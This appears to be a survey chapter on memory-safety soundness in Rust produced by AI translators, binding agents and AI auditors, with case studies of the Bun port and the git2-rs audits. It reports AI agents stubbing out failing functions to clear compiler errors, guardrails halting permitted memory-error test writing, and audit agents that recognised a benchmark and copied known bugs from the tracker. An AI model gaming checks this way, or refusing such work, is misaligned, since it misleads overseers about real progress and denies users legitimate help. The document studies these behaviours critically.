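In *C-to-Rust Fallacy*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) gave four translation tools 116 small C programs from a NIST test collection, each containing a deliberate memory-safety bug. Two of the tools, C2SaferRust and Flourine, use language models, and the other two use only conventional program analysis.

Of the 464 translations, 342 did not compile at first. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 then tried to repair them, but 51 still failed. The team searched the translations for bugs with AddressSanitizer, Rust's linter and an AI agent that used Miri to confirm suspected bugs. They found that 177 translations still had the original bug and that the translation tools had introduced 77 new ones. Some of the new bugs let a Rust panic spread into C code. The totals combine all four translation tools, so they are not error rates for language models.

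A faithful translation can preserve bugs. If a translator copies a C buffer overflow into an unsafe block, the result compiles and passes every test that the C program passed. Okhravi and colleagues still prefer this to silently changing what the program does, which they consider the worst way to handle undefined behaviour. They leave open whether it is best to stop with an error or to preserve the original behaviour. A benchmark that rewards only matching output would favour preserving it.

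### Bindings written by agents

Bindings test the relevant skill more directly because they are meant to put a safe interface over unchecked code. In *Crustify*, Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write bindings for the C libraries libgit2, which programs use to work with Git repositories, and FFmpeg, which processes audio and video. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the work. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote smaller parts, but the team stopped using them because their safety guardrails kept interrupting agents that were writing tests for memory errors.

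The agents work out the C library's rules, such as who owns each pointer and which function frees it. They then build wrappers from ffibox, a set of ready-made pointer types that never create a Rust reference to memory the C code might also use. This avoids many of the aliasing violations that McCormack and colleagues found in bindings. Each agent tests its wrappers under sanitizers and Miri. Other agents, often running a different model, then review the code and must support every report of undefined behaviour with a reproducer, a small program that demonstrates the bug.

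Supervised by one developer, the agents wrote bindings that cover 41.9% of libgit2's public functions and types and 42.8% of FFmpeg's. The libgit2 binding took about 52 hours and cost $2,308, and the FFmpeg binding took about 59 hours and cost $2,120. Unsafe blocks make up 16.6% of the code in each binding, excluding tests. Only 1.6% of the public functions in the libgit2 binding and 0.4% in the FFmpeg binding are unsafe by design choice, a count that leaves out technical conversions and functions that ffibox requires to be unsafe.

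The finished bindings have 4,758 tests, which execute about 99% of the Rust lines. All of them pass in normal builds and under the standard sanitizers. Miri could run only 1,298 of them, because the rest call C code.

Before the reviewers repaired the code, they found 21 defects that let Rust code cause undefined behaviour. Safe code alone could trigger ten of these, so they were soundness bugs. In one, a program could insert an identifier in Git's newer, longer format into a repository that used the older format, which made the C library write past the end of a buffer.

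By then, the agents' own tests had executed more than 97% of the Rust lines. Line coverage records whether a line has run, but not which values it ran with or which other calls came before it.

The ten bugs give a rough estimate of how often current models make such mistakes. The two bindings contain about 36,000 lines excluding tests, with roughly 6,000 of them in unsafe blocks, so the reviewers found one soundness bug per 3,600 lines, or per 600 lines of unsafe code. The true rate in the unreviewed code was higher, because reviewers can miss bugs and because Momeu and colleagues put some unsound functions in a separate category, such as one that let safe code set an error type to any integer.

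They also ran the review agents on git2-rs, an established libgit2 binding that its maintainers developed over several years. In 19 of its 64 source files, the agents found 25 defects that let safe code cause undefined behaviour, each with a reproducer. They found six such defects in the new libgit2 binding. The git2-rs review took 1.4 hours and cost $44.

The comparison seems to favour the models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the code. The agents had used sanitizers to remove bugs before the review, whereas the git2-rs project runs neither sanitizers nor Miri in its automated checks. The agents also had ffibox, and the two bindings cover different parts of the C library. Human developers with the same tools might have done as well. The result is still relevant to a team choosing between the two finished bindings, since the tools are part of how each was made.

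### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare the soundness of code written by models and by people on equivalent tasks. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) uses a human translation of the Unix commands as its baseline, but it assesses code quality rather than soundness, using Rust's linter, GPT-4o and manual inspection of the issues they report. It found that newer translation methods reduce some unsafe patterns but often introduce other problems, including possible panics and thread-safety concerns.

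| Study | Compiles | Correct results | Undefined behaviour | Sound interface | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud and colleagues | yes | yes | yes, in tests and within ESBMC's limits | no | accepted solutions to the same tasks |
| Nogueira and colleagues | yes | only errors that stop the program | only if the program stopped | no | none |
| Hassnain | no | yes | no | no | none |
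| Chen and colleagues (*C-to-Rust Fallacy*) | yes | no | yes | no | none |
| Momeu and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | partly, through a search for faulty cases | existing bindings with different coverage |

A suitable experiment would use modules that need unsafe code, such as a growable array, a shared counter or a binding to a small C library. Experienced Rust programmers and current models would write the same modules from the same documentation, with the same tools and a fixed budget. The tasks would have to be new so the models could not have seen solutions in training.

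Auditors would then receive the modules without comments or distinctive formatting and spend equal effort on each. They would count a module as unsound only if they could write a safe program that uses it and triggers undefined behaviour detected by Miri or a sanitizer. The main result would be the share of unsound modules among those that compile and pass their tests, because those are the modules a team might accept.

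Auditors also miss bugs, so the organisers would plant known faults in some modules, as Hassnain did. If the auditors find faults in a share f of the modules and detect a share d of the planted ones, f/d estimates the true share of faulty modules. With f at 14% and d at 70%, about 20% of the modules would be unsound. This assumes that planted faults are as easy to find as real ones. A verifier such as VeriFast could then check a sample of the modules in which the auditors found no faults.

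The human and AI groups would each need about 200 modules to distinguish an unsound share of 10% from one of 20% by the usual statistical standards. If an experienced programmer took a day to write each module, the human group would need 200 working days before any auditing, while the models could write their modules in a small fraction of that time.

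## Case reports of AI-written systems software

In May 2026, AI models translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Rust version is more than 20 times the size of the two bindings that Momeu and colleagues' agents wrote. Bun's development is public, so outsiders could search the code for unsound functions as soon as it appeared.

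Sumner (2026) gives the fullest account in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He founded Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025 and uses to run its coding tool, Claude Code. He now works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the port, so he is well informed but not neutral.

### A million lines in 11 days

Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun's team ran AddressSanitizer on every change and fuzzed the program around the clock, but kept finding memory leaks and uses of freed memory. In its plan for the rewrite, quoted in the forum thread *TWiR quote of the week*, the team counted 75 bugs that would not compile in a language with destructors, move semantics and a borrow checker. Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), instead called the quality of Bun's code the main problem in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*.

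Sumner chose a literal translation and left the conversion to idiomatic Rust for later. This let reviewers compare each new file with its original, but it also kept Zig's way of handling pointers.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, which produced a written guide. Claude then went through the data structures and recorded how long the target of each pointer should live. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 instances were running.

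None of the code worked at first, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Claude began removing errors by replacing the functions that contained them with empty stubs. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. He did not repair the stubs by hand.

The port of Bun took from 3 to 14 May and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. It replaced 535,496 lines of Zig and added 1,009,272 lines to the repository. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. heise's *AI Porting* quotes him telling critics on 5 May that there was a very high chance he would throw all the code away. He merged it into the main branch nine days later.

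The reviewing instances received only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One bug they caught came from a faithful translation. Bun uses a C library, libuv, to close a pipe (a channel between two programs). The library keeps a pointer to the pipe, finishes closing it a moment later, and then calls a function that frees its memory. The Rust version compiled, but it held the pipe in a `Box`, which frees its contents automatically at the end of the block. This left the library with a pointer to freed memory, which its callback would then free a second time. The fix was to tell Rust not to free the pipe.

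The port received little human review. michaellady (2026), in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, found no approving review by a person on the merged change, and nlsmdn (2026), in *Slopcoding at 90k GitHub Stars*, notes that both listed reviewers were bots. Sumner says he checked whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies and read much of the code himself alongside the Zig original.

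He merged only after Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks per platform, passed on all six supported platforms. The suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. michaellady notes that some tests changed in the last 48 hours before the merge, which weakens them as a standard. At least one changed for an innocent reason. It expected an error for a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version could read the file because it used less memory per level.

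The suite tests Bun through JavaScript programs, so it reaches an internal Rust function only in the ways that Bun itself calls it.

### A check that the compiler removed

The port brought in a kind of error that the Zig version did not have. Many of Bun's methods take `&mut self`, which promises the compiler exclusive access to the object, but then call back into other code that may change the same object through a second pointer. The following example is made up:

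```rust
fn read_all(&mut self) {
    while !self.closed {
        // the callback may close this connection
        (self.on_data)(self.owner);
    }
}
```

Here `owner` is a raw pointer that leads back to the connection. If the callback closes the connection, the loop should end. But the compiler may assume that `closed` cannot change during the call, so it can test the value once and skip the later tests.

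According to michaellady, an audit during the port listed 277 places with this risk, of which 73 remained after closer examination. In 23 of these, the auditors inspected the optimised machine code and confirmed that it was wrong. In one, the program could keep using an encryption object after a callback had freed it. Another 46 had undefined behaviour that the current compiler happened to translate harmlessly.

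These cases come from a real program, unlike Yu and colleagues' contrived example of harm from an aliasing violation. The tests had not exposed the cases.

The team fixed 22 of the 23 methods. It also changed the tool that generates the code connecting JavaScript and Rust, so that methods receive a shared reference by default, without the false guarantee of exclusive access. The remaining method, `handle_reading`, still had the fault two days after the merge, though the team had fixed three similar methods in the same file. michaellady used AI agents for this analysis and corrected an earlier version that had wrongly reported the general fix as missing.

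### A path that outlived its text

On 15 May, the day after the merge, a Rust programmer with the user name AwesomeQubic opened issue 30719 in Bun's public tracker. It reported that safe code could cause undefined behaviour through `PathString`, a type that stores a file path as an address and a length. The code below is a simplified version:

```rust
pub struct PathString {
    ptr: *const u8,
    len: usize,
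}

impl PathString {
    pub fn init(text: &[u8]) -> PathString {
        PathString { ptr: text.as_ptr(), len: text.len() }
    }
    pub fn slice(&self) -> &[u8] {
        unsafe { core::slice::from_raw_parts(self.ptr, self.len) }
    }
}
```

A caller can use it like this:

```rust
let text = String::from("config.json");
let path = PathString::init(text.as_bytes());
drop(text);                        // frees the characters
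println!("{:?}", path.slice());    // reads them anyway
```

The function `init` receives a borrowed reference but stores only the bare address. The compiler therefore has no record that `path` depends on `text`, and lets the program free `text` first. The signature of `slice` ties the returned reference to `path`, which still exists, so the compiler also accepts the last line, with no unsafe code in the caller.

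Random Chaos's *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks*, an AI-generated summary of the issue, describes the same sequence of calls in the original reproducer. Miri stopped at `slice` and reported a reference to freed memory.

In Zig, such a type breaks no language rule, because programmers are responsible for tracking how long memory lives. The port exposed the type through a safe Rust interface that still relied on programmers to do this. That interface was unsound even if Bun's own code always kept the text alive long enough and no user ever saw a crash.

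The project responded with pull request 30728, which made `init` an unsafe function and documented that the text must outlive the `PathString`. The other option was to add a lifetime to the type, as in `PathString<'a>`, so that the compiler would reject `drop(text)`, but this would have meant reworking about 70 calls to the function. With the quicker fix, safe code can no longer call `init`, but a person or a model has to check each unsafe call.

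The issue's title condemned the entire codebase, and one reproducer is not enough evidence for that. But nlsmdn reports that another user filed an issue about a different case of undefined behaviour the same day, and that AwesomeQubic found more cases within minutes. Both issues had the same cause, a pattern that is acceptable in Zig but unsound in Rust.

### The audit of 21 May

A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an audit, labelled as AI-generated, of the port. It counted 13,365 unsafe blocks with a single search command that anyone can repeat. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay. The audit traced two-thirds of the blocks to performance, habits carried over from Zig, and calls to code in other languages. Most of the blocks that call other languages have to stay, behind safe wrappers.

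A block counted as fixed only if safe code could no longer cause undefined behaviour in a release build. Checks that run only in debug builds did not qualify, nor did wrappers that merely hide the condition.

Deciding whether an unsafe block is removable requires reading the code around it, while the search command can count blocks without that step. The audit grouped the blocks into 15 patterns and decided most outcomes with three questions. Two classifiers answered each question independently, and an adjudicator checked their answers against the code where they disagreed. Only blocks in the four largest patterns were assessed individually in this way, so the outcomes for the other 11 patterns are estimates.

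This procedure can miss errors if both classifiers are instances of the same model, because they may make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question wrongly for 10% of the blocks. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of the blocks, and the adjudicator examines all the other errors. If their errors are identical, they never disagree, and the adjudicator examines none of that 10%. The audit advises readers to trust its figures less where agreement was low, but agreement can also be high because the classifiers share errors.

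The audit also listed safe functions that were already unsound, each with a "claimed" sequence of calls that would trigger the fault. This is weaker evidence than the working reproducers that Momeu and colleagues required from their reviewers. Repairing these functions was the first of the audit's eight recommended steps and was expected to leave the number of unsafe blocks unchanged. A repair can also increase that number, as with `PathString`, where every call to `init` has to be in an unsafe block after the change.

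As of 8 July, Sumner counted roughly 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, only slightly fewer than in May. The blocks covered about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or 3.5%, and 78% of the blocks were a single line long. He expected the share to fall as the team refactored the code.

Reviewers have to read more code than the 3.5% figure suggests, because the safe code around an unsafe block also needs review. nlsmdn found unsafe blocks in 56% of the port's files, so the code to review is closer to half the program. nlsmdn also calculated that Bun had about twice as many unsafe blocks per line as Deno, another JavaScript runtime written partly in Rust. That comparison favours Deno because Deno keeps the code that connects it to a C++ JavaScript engine in a separate library, while Bun keeps everything in one place.

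### Defects after the merge

Within two days of the merge, the team fixed 36 security faults that an audit had found in the runtime, its package manager and other parts. michaellady reports that the same change left out three automatically generated fixes. One would have introduced a use-after-free bug, another stored a short-lived reference as if it were permanent, and the third did not fix the fault it was meant to fix. A later review caught all three.

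*Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (Sumner, June 2026) describes how AI agents worked through 2,327 notes left in the code during the port. About 495 of the notes led to a real correction or to the completion of an unfinished check. The team kept 101 to handle individually because the changes, which included work on pointer provenance under Stacked Borrows, were too risky to make in bulk.

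CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer, pointed out two memory problems in its review of that change. First, a buffer type treated all of its storage as valid data, including slots that the program had not filled, much like the half-full `Buffer` after `grow`. A comment in the source already described this problem. Second, a thread pool's counter could miss one of the pool's users, so the program might free the pool while that user still needed it. The port had deliberately copied this bug from the Zig original and included a comment explaining that it was there.

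Sumner's July account lists 19 known regressions (things the port broke), all fixed by then. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always evaluates its argument, but Rust's release builds leave out `debug_assert!` by default. One such line also added a file to a list, so release builds never added the file.

Another regression shows the benefit of moving to Rust. Bun keeps long file names in a list that grows in blocks. The port used a placeholder block size of 64 instead of the original's much larger number, which lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272. Real projects exceeded this limit and also hit an off-by-one error that the port had copied from Zig. The Rust version stopped with an error, but the Zig builds for macOS and Linux had bounds checks turned off and would have written past the end of the array.

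Automatic clean-up also reduced memory use. In Sumner's test, the last Zig version used 6,745 MB after bundling the same project 2,000 times, and the Rust version used 609 MB.

Claude Code has used the Rust port of Bun since version 2.1.181, released on 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program on his own computer. The port's stable release, which Sumner had promised for 7 July, followed on 20 August as *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). On 10 October, Sumner (2026) announced fixes for another 166 issues in *Bun v1.4.3*, but these cover the whole product, so the figure is not a count of defects from the port.

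Sumner wrote in July that hardly anyone had noticed the switch in Claude Code. This is good evidence that the port works in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that it is sound, because soundness also depends on callers that nobody has written yet.

New code is arriving quickly, and each change may call a safe function that the May audit flagged or add a line like the one in `grow`. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counted 15,800 commits by the project's bot in one month and 790 by Sumner. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that the bot's open pull requests rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. A small team cannot review changes at that rate as carefully as unsafe code requires.

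### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes its security team's use of AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for reading and writing GIF images, in Rust. Image libraries are a natural choice because they process untrusted files, and a malformed file can exploit a memory error.

According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the Rust library runs about as fast as the C original, and the project showed that AI translations still need human oversight.

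Differential fuzzing compares the two versions on generated inputs, much as Hassnain's tests did. The method suits giflib because an image file is a self-contained input and the decoded pictures are easy to compare. It can try millions of malformed files that nobody would think to include in a test suite like Bun's.

The method is least informative for the inputs that motivated the rewrite. If a malformed file makes the C version write past the end of a buffer, its output doesn't show what the Rust version should do, so Hassnain excluded such inputs from his comparison. A person has to decide whether the new library should reject the file or read part of it. The fuzzer also varies only the input files, not the programs that call the library, so it would probably miss a function like `slice`.

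### Comparing the cases

The bindings to libgit2 and FFmpeg described earlier are the best comparison, because Momeu and colleagues also reported what they found about soundness.

| Case | Size | Main checks | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | about 780,000 lines of Rust | existing test suite, AddressSanitizer, fuzzing of parsers; Miri on part of the code | AI instances; one engineer read part of the code |
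| libgit2 and FFmpeg bindings | about 36,000 lines | new tests under sanitizers, Miri where possible | AI agents that had to supply reproducers; one developer supervised |
| giflib | one small library | differential fuzzing against the C original | AI with human oversight |

Unsafe blocks make up 3.5% of Bun's code and 16.6% of the code in each binding, but the bindings probably have sounder interfaces. The agents that worked on the bindings aimed for soundness from the start. The aim in Bun was to reproduce the Zig code, and the serious search for unsound functions began after the merge. The share of unsafe code mainly reflects how much of a program's work involves C, and Bun's share is lower because it contains large amounts of ordinary code, such as parsers.

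AI reviewers caught serious errors in both projects, including the double free of the pipe. They missed the fault in `PathString`, although at least two of them would have read the code. Their main task was to compare the Rust code with the Zig code, and `PathString` matched the Zig version. A reviewer who had been asked whether any safe program could misuse the type would have had a better chance of finding the fault.

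### Which projects people report

Successful ports are more likely to become public. If Sumner had thrown the code away, as he thought likely on 5 May, there would have been no detailed article with costs and regression counts. Companies that sell AI models also have a reason to publicise projects like this one, as Lockwood noted of Anthropic, whose valuation depends partly on what its models can do.

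Critics are also selective about which programs they examine. Bun has more than 90,000 stars on GitHub, and the port angered many programmers, some of whom went looking for faults. Nobody searched the Zig version in a comparable way for violations of Rust's rules, and few human-written Rust programs of this size have had such a search. The number of faults found in the port therefore can't show whether a human team would have made fewer.

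The conditions were also unusual. Bun had a language-independent test suite, access to an unreleased model, and an owner that could supply $165,000 worth of AI computing. All three projects started from existing C or Zig code, whose behaviour the new code could imitate or had to fit. A team that asks a model for a new sandbox has no earlier version to compare it with, and must specify the required behaviour before testing it.

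## Experiments with AI models as code auditors

The AI instances that reviewed Bun's port did not notice that safe code could misuse `PathString`. If models write low-level code at that pace, models will also have to review most of it. Experiments now measure fairly well how often AI auditors report bugs that don't exist, but measuring how many real bugs they miss is much harder.

### Freed memory in a safe program

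The fault in `ssh2`, the binding for secure connections mentioned earlier, shows what an auditor of a safe interface has to do. Momeu and Sen give a program that triggers it. These are the essential lines:

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
// ... connect `session` to a server ...
let first = session.auth_methods("root").unwrap();
let _second = session.auth_methods("root").unwrap();
println!("{first}"); // reads freed memory
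```

The opening line makes the compiler reject any unsafe code in the program. `first` refers to text in a buffer that the C library frees on the second call.

The compiler accepts this because the text in `first` is typed as lasting as long as the session, which still exists. Both calls borrow the session only for reading, so Rust lets the borrows overlap. The program would be safe if the binding copied the text into a Rust string before returning it.

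To find such a bug, an auditor has to read the code on both sides of the boundary and notice that the Rust type guarantees something the C library does not. The auditor then has to write a program that exploits the difference.

### 24 audits of one library

Momeu and Sen measured how well AI agents do this by having them audit a single version of git2-rs, the established binding to libgit2. They tested Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model with downloadable weights. The agents could read the Rust and C code, search the internet, and run programs under sanitizers and Miri, but they had no fuzzer or static analyser.

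The audits differed only in the model and the written guidance, which had four possible parts: a list of objectives, a list of common hazards, rules for reporting, and a target of 25 findings. DeepSeek ran with no guidance, with each part alone, and with all four parts, while Claude ran only with no guidance and with all four parts. Each of these eight configurations had three audits. The 24 audits cost $87 in total and produced 838 findings.

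A third model, Claude Fable 5.2, judged each finding by reading the code and the stored evidence, without being told which model or guidance had produced it. It rated one finding false, a report of a panic that the function's documentation describes. It left nine others undecided and rated 46 real but trivial.

No person graded the findings, and the judge comes from the same company as one of the auditors. As a check, Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 50 randomly chosen findings and rated none false. Agents also reran the 33 complete programs stored with those findings, and 31 gave the recorded result.

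The audits overlapped heavily, so the 838 findings describe only 116 distinct defects, of which 36 are undefined behaviour. The agents found the defects mainly by reading the code. On average, DeepSeek's audits that stored no sanitizer report found as many previously unreported defects as those that did.

A maintainer still needs evidence, and the agents often left it out unless asked. The reporting rules required each finding to cover one defect, claim no more than the evidence showed and include the output of a run. Between 17% and 51% of findings met these requirements in configurations without the rules, compared with 74% to 81% in those with them. But the demand for evidence also made agents discard real bugs that they could not demonstrate. With full guidance, Claude left 91 suspected defects unreported, and the judge considered 28 of them real. Without guidance, it left 124 unreported,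 and the judge considered 13 of them real.

### Why agents miss incomplete contracts

When given no list of objectives, both models looked for undefined behaviour, wrong results, panics and memory leaks. None of these audits found a new defect in the safety contract of an unsafe function. When the instructions named contracts as an objective, the models found at most three such defects per audit.

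Of the 17 contract findings, nine were supported by argument alone. Only six came with a program that followed the documentation and still caused undefined behaviour, and four of those six demonstrated the same omission. A function called `from_raw` turns a C pointer into a Rust object that will later free the memory, but its documentation omits this. A caller who also frees the pointer breaks no documented rule, but the program then frees the memory twice.

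Momeu and Sen conclude that agents examine only what they are told to examine, and even then do not work through contracts systematically. Momeu and Sen did not test why, but one likely reason is that a missing condition leaves no suspicious line to notice, so the auditor has to work out everything a caller could do wrong and compare that list with the documentation. The models also disagreed about what counts as a defect here. The judge rated 14 of the 17 findings trivial, while the second grader rated 14 of them real.

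This weakness affects repairs like the one in Bun, which made `PathString::init` unsafe and documented a condition that callers must meet. The repair removed a soundness bug of a kind that agents are good at finding, but it added a written contract, and agents are poor at judging whether such contracts are complete.

### Precision and recall

Two fractions describe an auditor's performance:

precision = real findings ÷ all findings

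recall = defects found ÷ defects present

One false finding in 838 means a precision of about 99.9%, or 98.8% if the nine undecided findings also count as false. Neither figure measures recall, since an auditor who reports one obvious bug and misses all the others still has perfect precision.

One of DeepSeek's audits came close to this. The judge rated none of its 18 findings false, but all of them repeated bugs already in the project's public tracker. The 24 audits together found 51 defects in the same code that were not public, and this audit found none of them. Copying from the tracker was a general problem. In 15 of DeepSeek's 18 audits, the agent stated in its reasoning that it was taking part in a benchmark, and several audits reproduced the listed bugs before searching for others.

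The auditors' recall on git2-rs is unknown because nobody knows how many defects it contains, but the published counts give an upper limit. On average, an audit found about 15 of the 51 non-public defects, or 29%, and the best audits found 30. True recall would be lower if there are defects that all 24 audits missed.

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many defects no audit found. If a biologist marks the fish in one catch and few fish in the next catch have marks, the lake must contain many more fish than the two catches did. Here, each audit is a catch and the defects are the fish. Of the 51 defects found, 15 appeared in only one audit, which suggests that the audits missed others.

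A simple version of the method, the jackknife, asks how many defects would be lost if one audit had not taken place. With t audits and f₁ defects that only one audit found, the average loss is f₁/t, here 15/24 or about 0.6. Extrapolating from this loss gives an estimate of the total, where S is the number of distinct defects found:

N = S + f₁ × (t − 1)/t = 51 + 15 × 23/24 ≈ 65

By this estimate, about 14 non-public defects remained. The study's own data provide a test of the method, because it can also be applied to the three audits of a single configuration:

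| Configuration | Non-public defects found | Found by only one of three audits | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, no guidance | 32 | 12 | 40 |
| Claude, full guidance | 26 | 12 | 34 |
| DeepSeek, target only | 38 | 10 | 45 |
| DeepSeek, full guidance | 25 | 8 | 30 |

Every estimate is below the 51 known defects. The method works well if another audit of the same kind has a fair chance of finding any given defect. In practice, audits that use a particular model with particular instructions rarely find some defects even once. The estimate of 65 is probably too low for the same reason, and it cannot include defects that no current agent would recognise. It covers wrong results, panics and leaks as well as undefined behaviour.

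With a target of 25 findings, DeepSeek's audits found 22 to 30 non-public defects each, compared with 0 to 18 without guidance. Claude's audits ended after spending about $10 of a $15 budget, with or without a target. Restricting DeepSeek to three named objectives reduced its count to between one and seven. Agents check contracts only on request, but a narrow request makes them find fewer defects overall. Running a separate audit for each objective would avoid this problem, and a team could afford many at the study's average cost of under $4 per audit.

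### Sixteen libraries and the Linux kernel

Momeu and Sen then used their auditor, which is part of the Crustify system that also writes bindings, on 16 widely used Rust libraries. Most are bindings to C or C++ software such as OpenSSL, SQLite and the JavaScript engine V8. The audits produced 284 confirmed findings:

| Kind of defect | Findings |
|---|---|
| undefined behaviour | 225 |
| insufficient contract of an unsafe function | 36 |
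| behaviour that differs from the underlying library | 23 |

All but eight findings came with a reproducer, and the median audit cost $44. Safe code alone could trigger 202 of the 225 cases of undefined behaviour. More than half of the 225 involved a reference that outlived its memory or a value that crossed the boundary unchecked. The team reported 83 findings to maintainers, who had fixed 26 by late November 2026 and rejected none. The maintainers' responses are stronger evidence of precision than a model's grades, although most of the reports were still open.

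One of the repaired bugs was in the binding to OpenSSL, which many programs use for encryption. A function named `init` prepares a certificate check, runs the caller's code and then cleans up. The clean-up left behind a pointer to the certificate. A program could let `init` finish, destroy the certificate and then call `verify_cert`, which wrote to the freed memory. According to a comment in the binding, `verify_cert` worked only during `init`, but the compiler doesn't enforce comments, and the function was marked safe. The repaired clean-up also clears the pointer, so the late call returns an error.

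The team also audited the Linux kernel's Rust abstractions, the safe interfaces through which drivers written in Rust use the kernel's C code. In 1 hour and 45 minutes, the agent found 11 cases of undefined behaviour and four insufficient contracts. It wrote kernel tests to demonstrate them, and KASAN, the kernel's address sanitizer, confirmed eight of the bugs.

Each kernel bug occurs only if Rust code inside the kernel uses an interface in a specific way, and the team did not show that an ordinary program could trigger any of them. The kernel project would class them as bugs rather than vulnerabilities. The kernel had only one audit, so the number of remaining bugs cannot be estimated from the overlap between audits.

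### Auditors tested on known bugs

Researchers can calculate recall by testing a tool on known bugs. *UnsafeChecker* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a conventional static analyser, a useful comparison because it contains no AI model. UnsafeChecker tracks the owner, size and alignment of each piece of memory, and whether its contents are still valid. It detected 36 of 53 known bugs, a recall of 67.9%, and 51.6% of its alerts were correct. It also found 114 new bugs in public Rust packages, 45 of which developers have confirmed.

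One of its examples is a map whose iterator should only list the keys. To see whether a slot is occupied, the iterator makes a bitwise copy of the slot's value. When the copy goes out of scope, Rust frees the text that the value owns. The map still points to that text, so the next lookup returns freed memory.

These figures suggest that agents raise far fewer false alarms than the analyser, but nobody has compared them on the same code. UnsafeChecker also does not cover data races or the behaviour of foreign code, which account for many of the bugs in git2-rs. Its recall is probably higher on known bugs than on all bugs, because the bugs people have already found tend to be easier to find.

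*Safe4U* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines static analysis with a language model to check whether safe functions meet the contracts of the unsafe functions they call. For example, an unsafe function may require an index to be at least zero and below the length. If the safe function that calls it checks only for negative numbers, it meets only half of the contract. Models overlook such gaps when the documentation is long, so Safe4U splits each contract into separate conditions. It then asks the model about one condition at a time and provides examples of how real code satisfies conditions of that type.

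Safe4U identified nine of 11 known unsound functions. In a scan of 2,849 safe functions from popular libraries, it found 22 that were not previously known to be unsound, and developers confirmed and fixed 16 of them. But it takes each contract as given, so a function that follows an incomplete contract would pass. It would also not examine `grow` in the `Buffer` example, because `grow` calls no unsafe function.

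The results are much worse in *RUSTMIZAN* (2026), a benchmark built from 42 published memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust libraries. Its 173 programs include vulnerable and repaired versions, and each is a whole library, a single file or a single function with whatever it needs to compile. Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to classify each program as vulnerable or not and locate any vulnerability.

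The models classified between 56% and 65% of the programs correctly. Apparently 95 of the 173 programs (about 55%) were vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have done nearly as well as the weaker two. The models' F1 scores for finding the faulty lines were between 17% and 23%. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 100% only if both are perfect.

Several differences help explain the contrast with Momeu and Sen's results. The models are older, and they had to find one particular bug, whereas an agent auditing a library gets credit for any real defect. The benchmark also treats all repaired code as safe. Momeu and Sen found many unknown bugs in popular libraries, so some answers that the benchmark marked wrong may have been right.

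All four models located bugs better when given single functions than when given whole libraries. Claude's F1 score, for instance, rose from 17.9% to 39.4%. An auditor of real code can't take full advantage of this, because someone must first know which function to extract.

Misleading comments and names reduced the average F1 score for finding faulty lines from 21.0% to 15.4%. This matters for code written by models, which may include a confidently worded safety comment above a faulty operation. The comment in `get` that the length never exceeds the capacity became false when somebody added `grow`.

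### Telling the auditor the rule

A correct comment can greatly help an AI auditor find logic bugs, according to an experiment in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Logic bugs violate a program's own rules, often without causing a crash or a sanitizer report. The auditor therefore has to know the rule, which developers may never have written down.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026, nine in the database SQLite and the rest in image and compression libraries. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired source code and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if an input made the unrepaired and repaired programs behave differently. For each bug, the model had three runs with the source code alone and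 three in which it was also given the invariant that the bug violates.

| Method | Bugs found from source alone | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the execution engine |
| fuzzing assisted by the model | 0 | 1 |

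An informal proof is a written argument, not checked by machine, that the code is correct. This method improved the most when the model was given the invariant, and the model then found the failure every time. This is probably because a proof needs a statement to prove, and a model that has to guess the statement may choose one that the faulty code satisfies.

The scoring assumes that a successful input comes from correct reasoning rather than luck. Some luck is possible with 1,000 attempts per run, but the fuzzing results suggest that random success was rare.

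Newer models are better at inferring the rule. When reviewing the source code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The same project also found new bugs in macOS and in security-critical code such as Linux's eBPF verifier.

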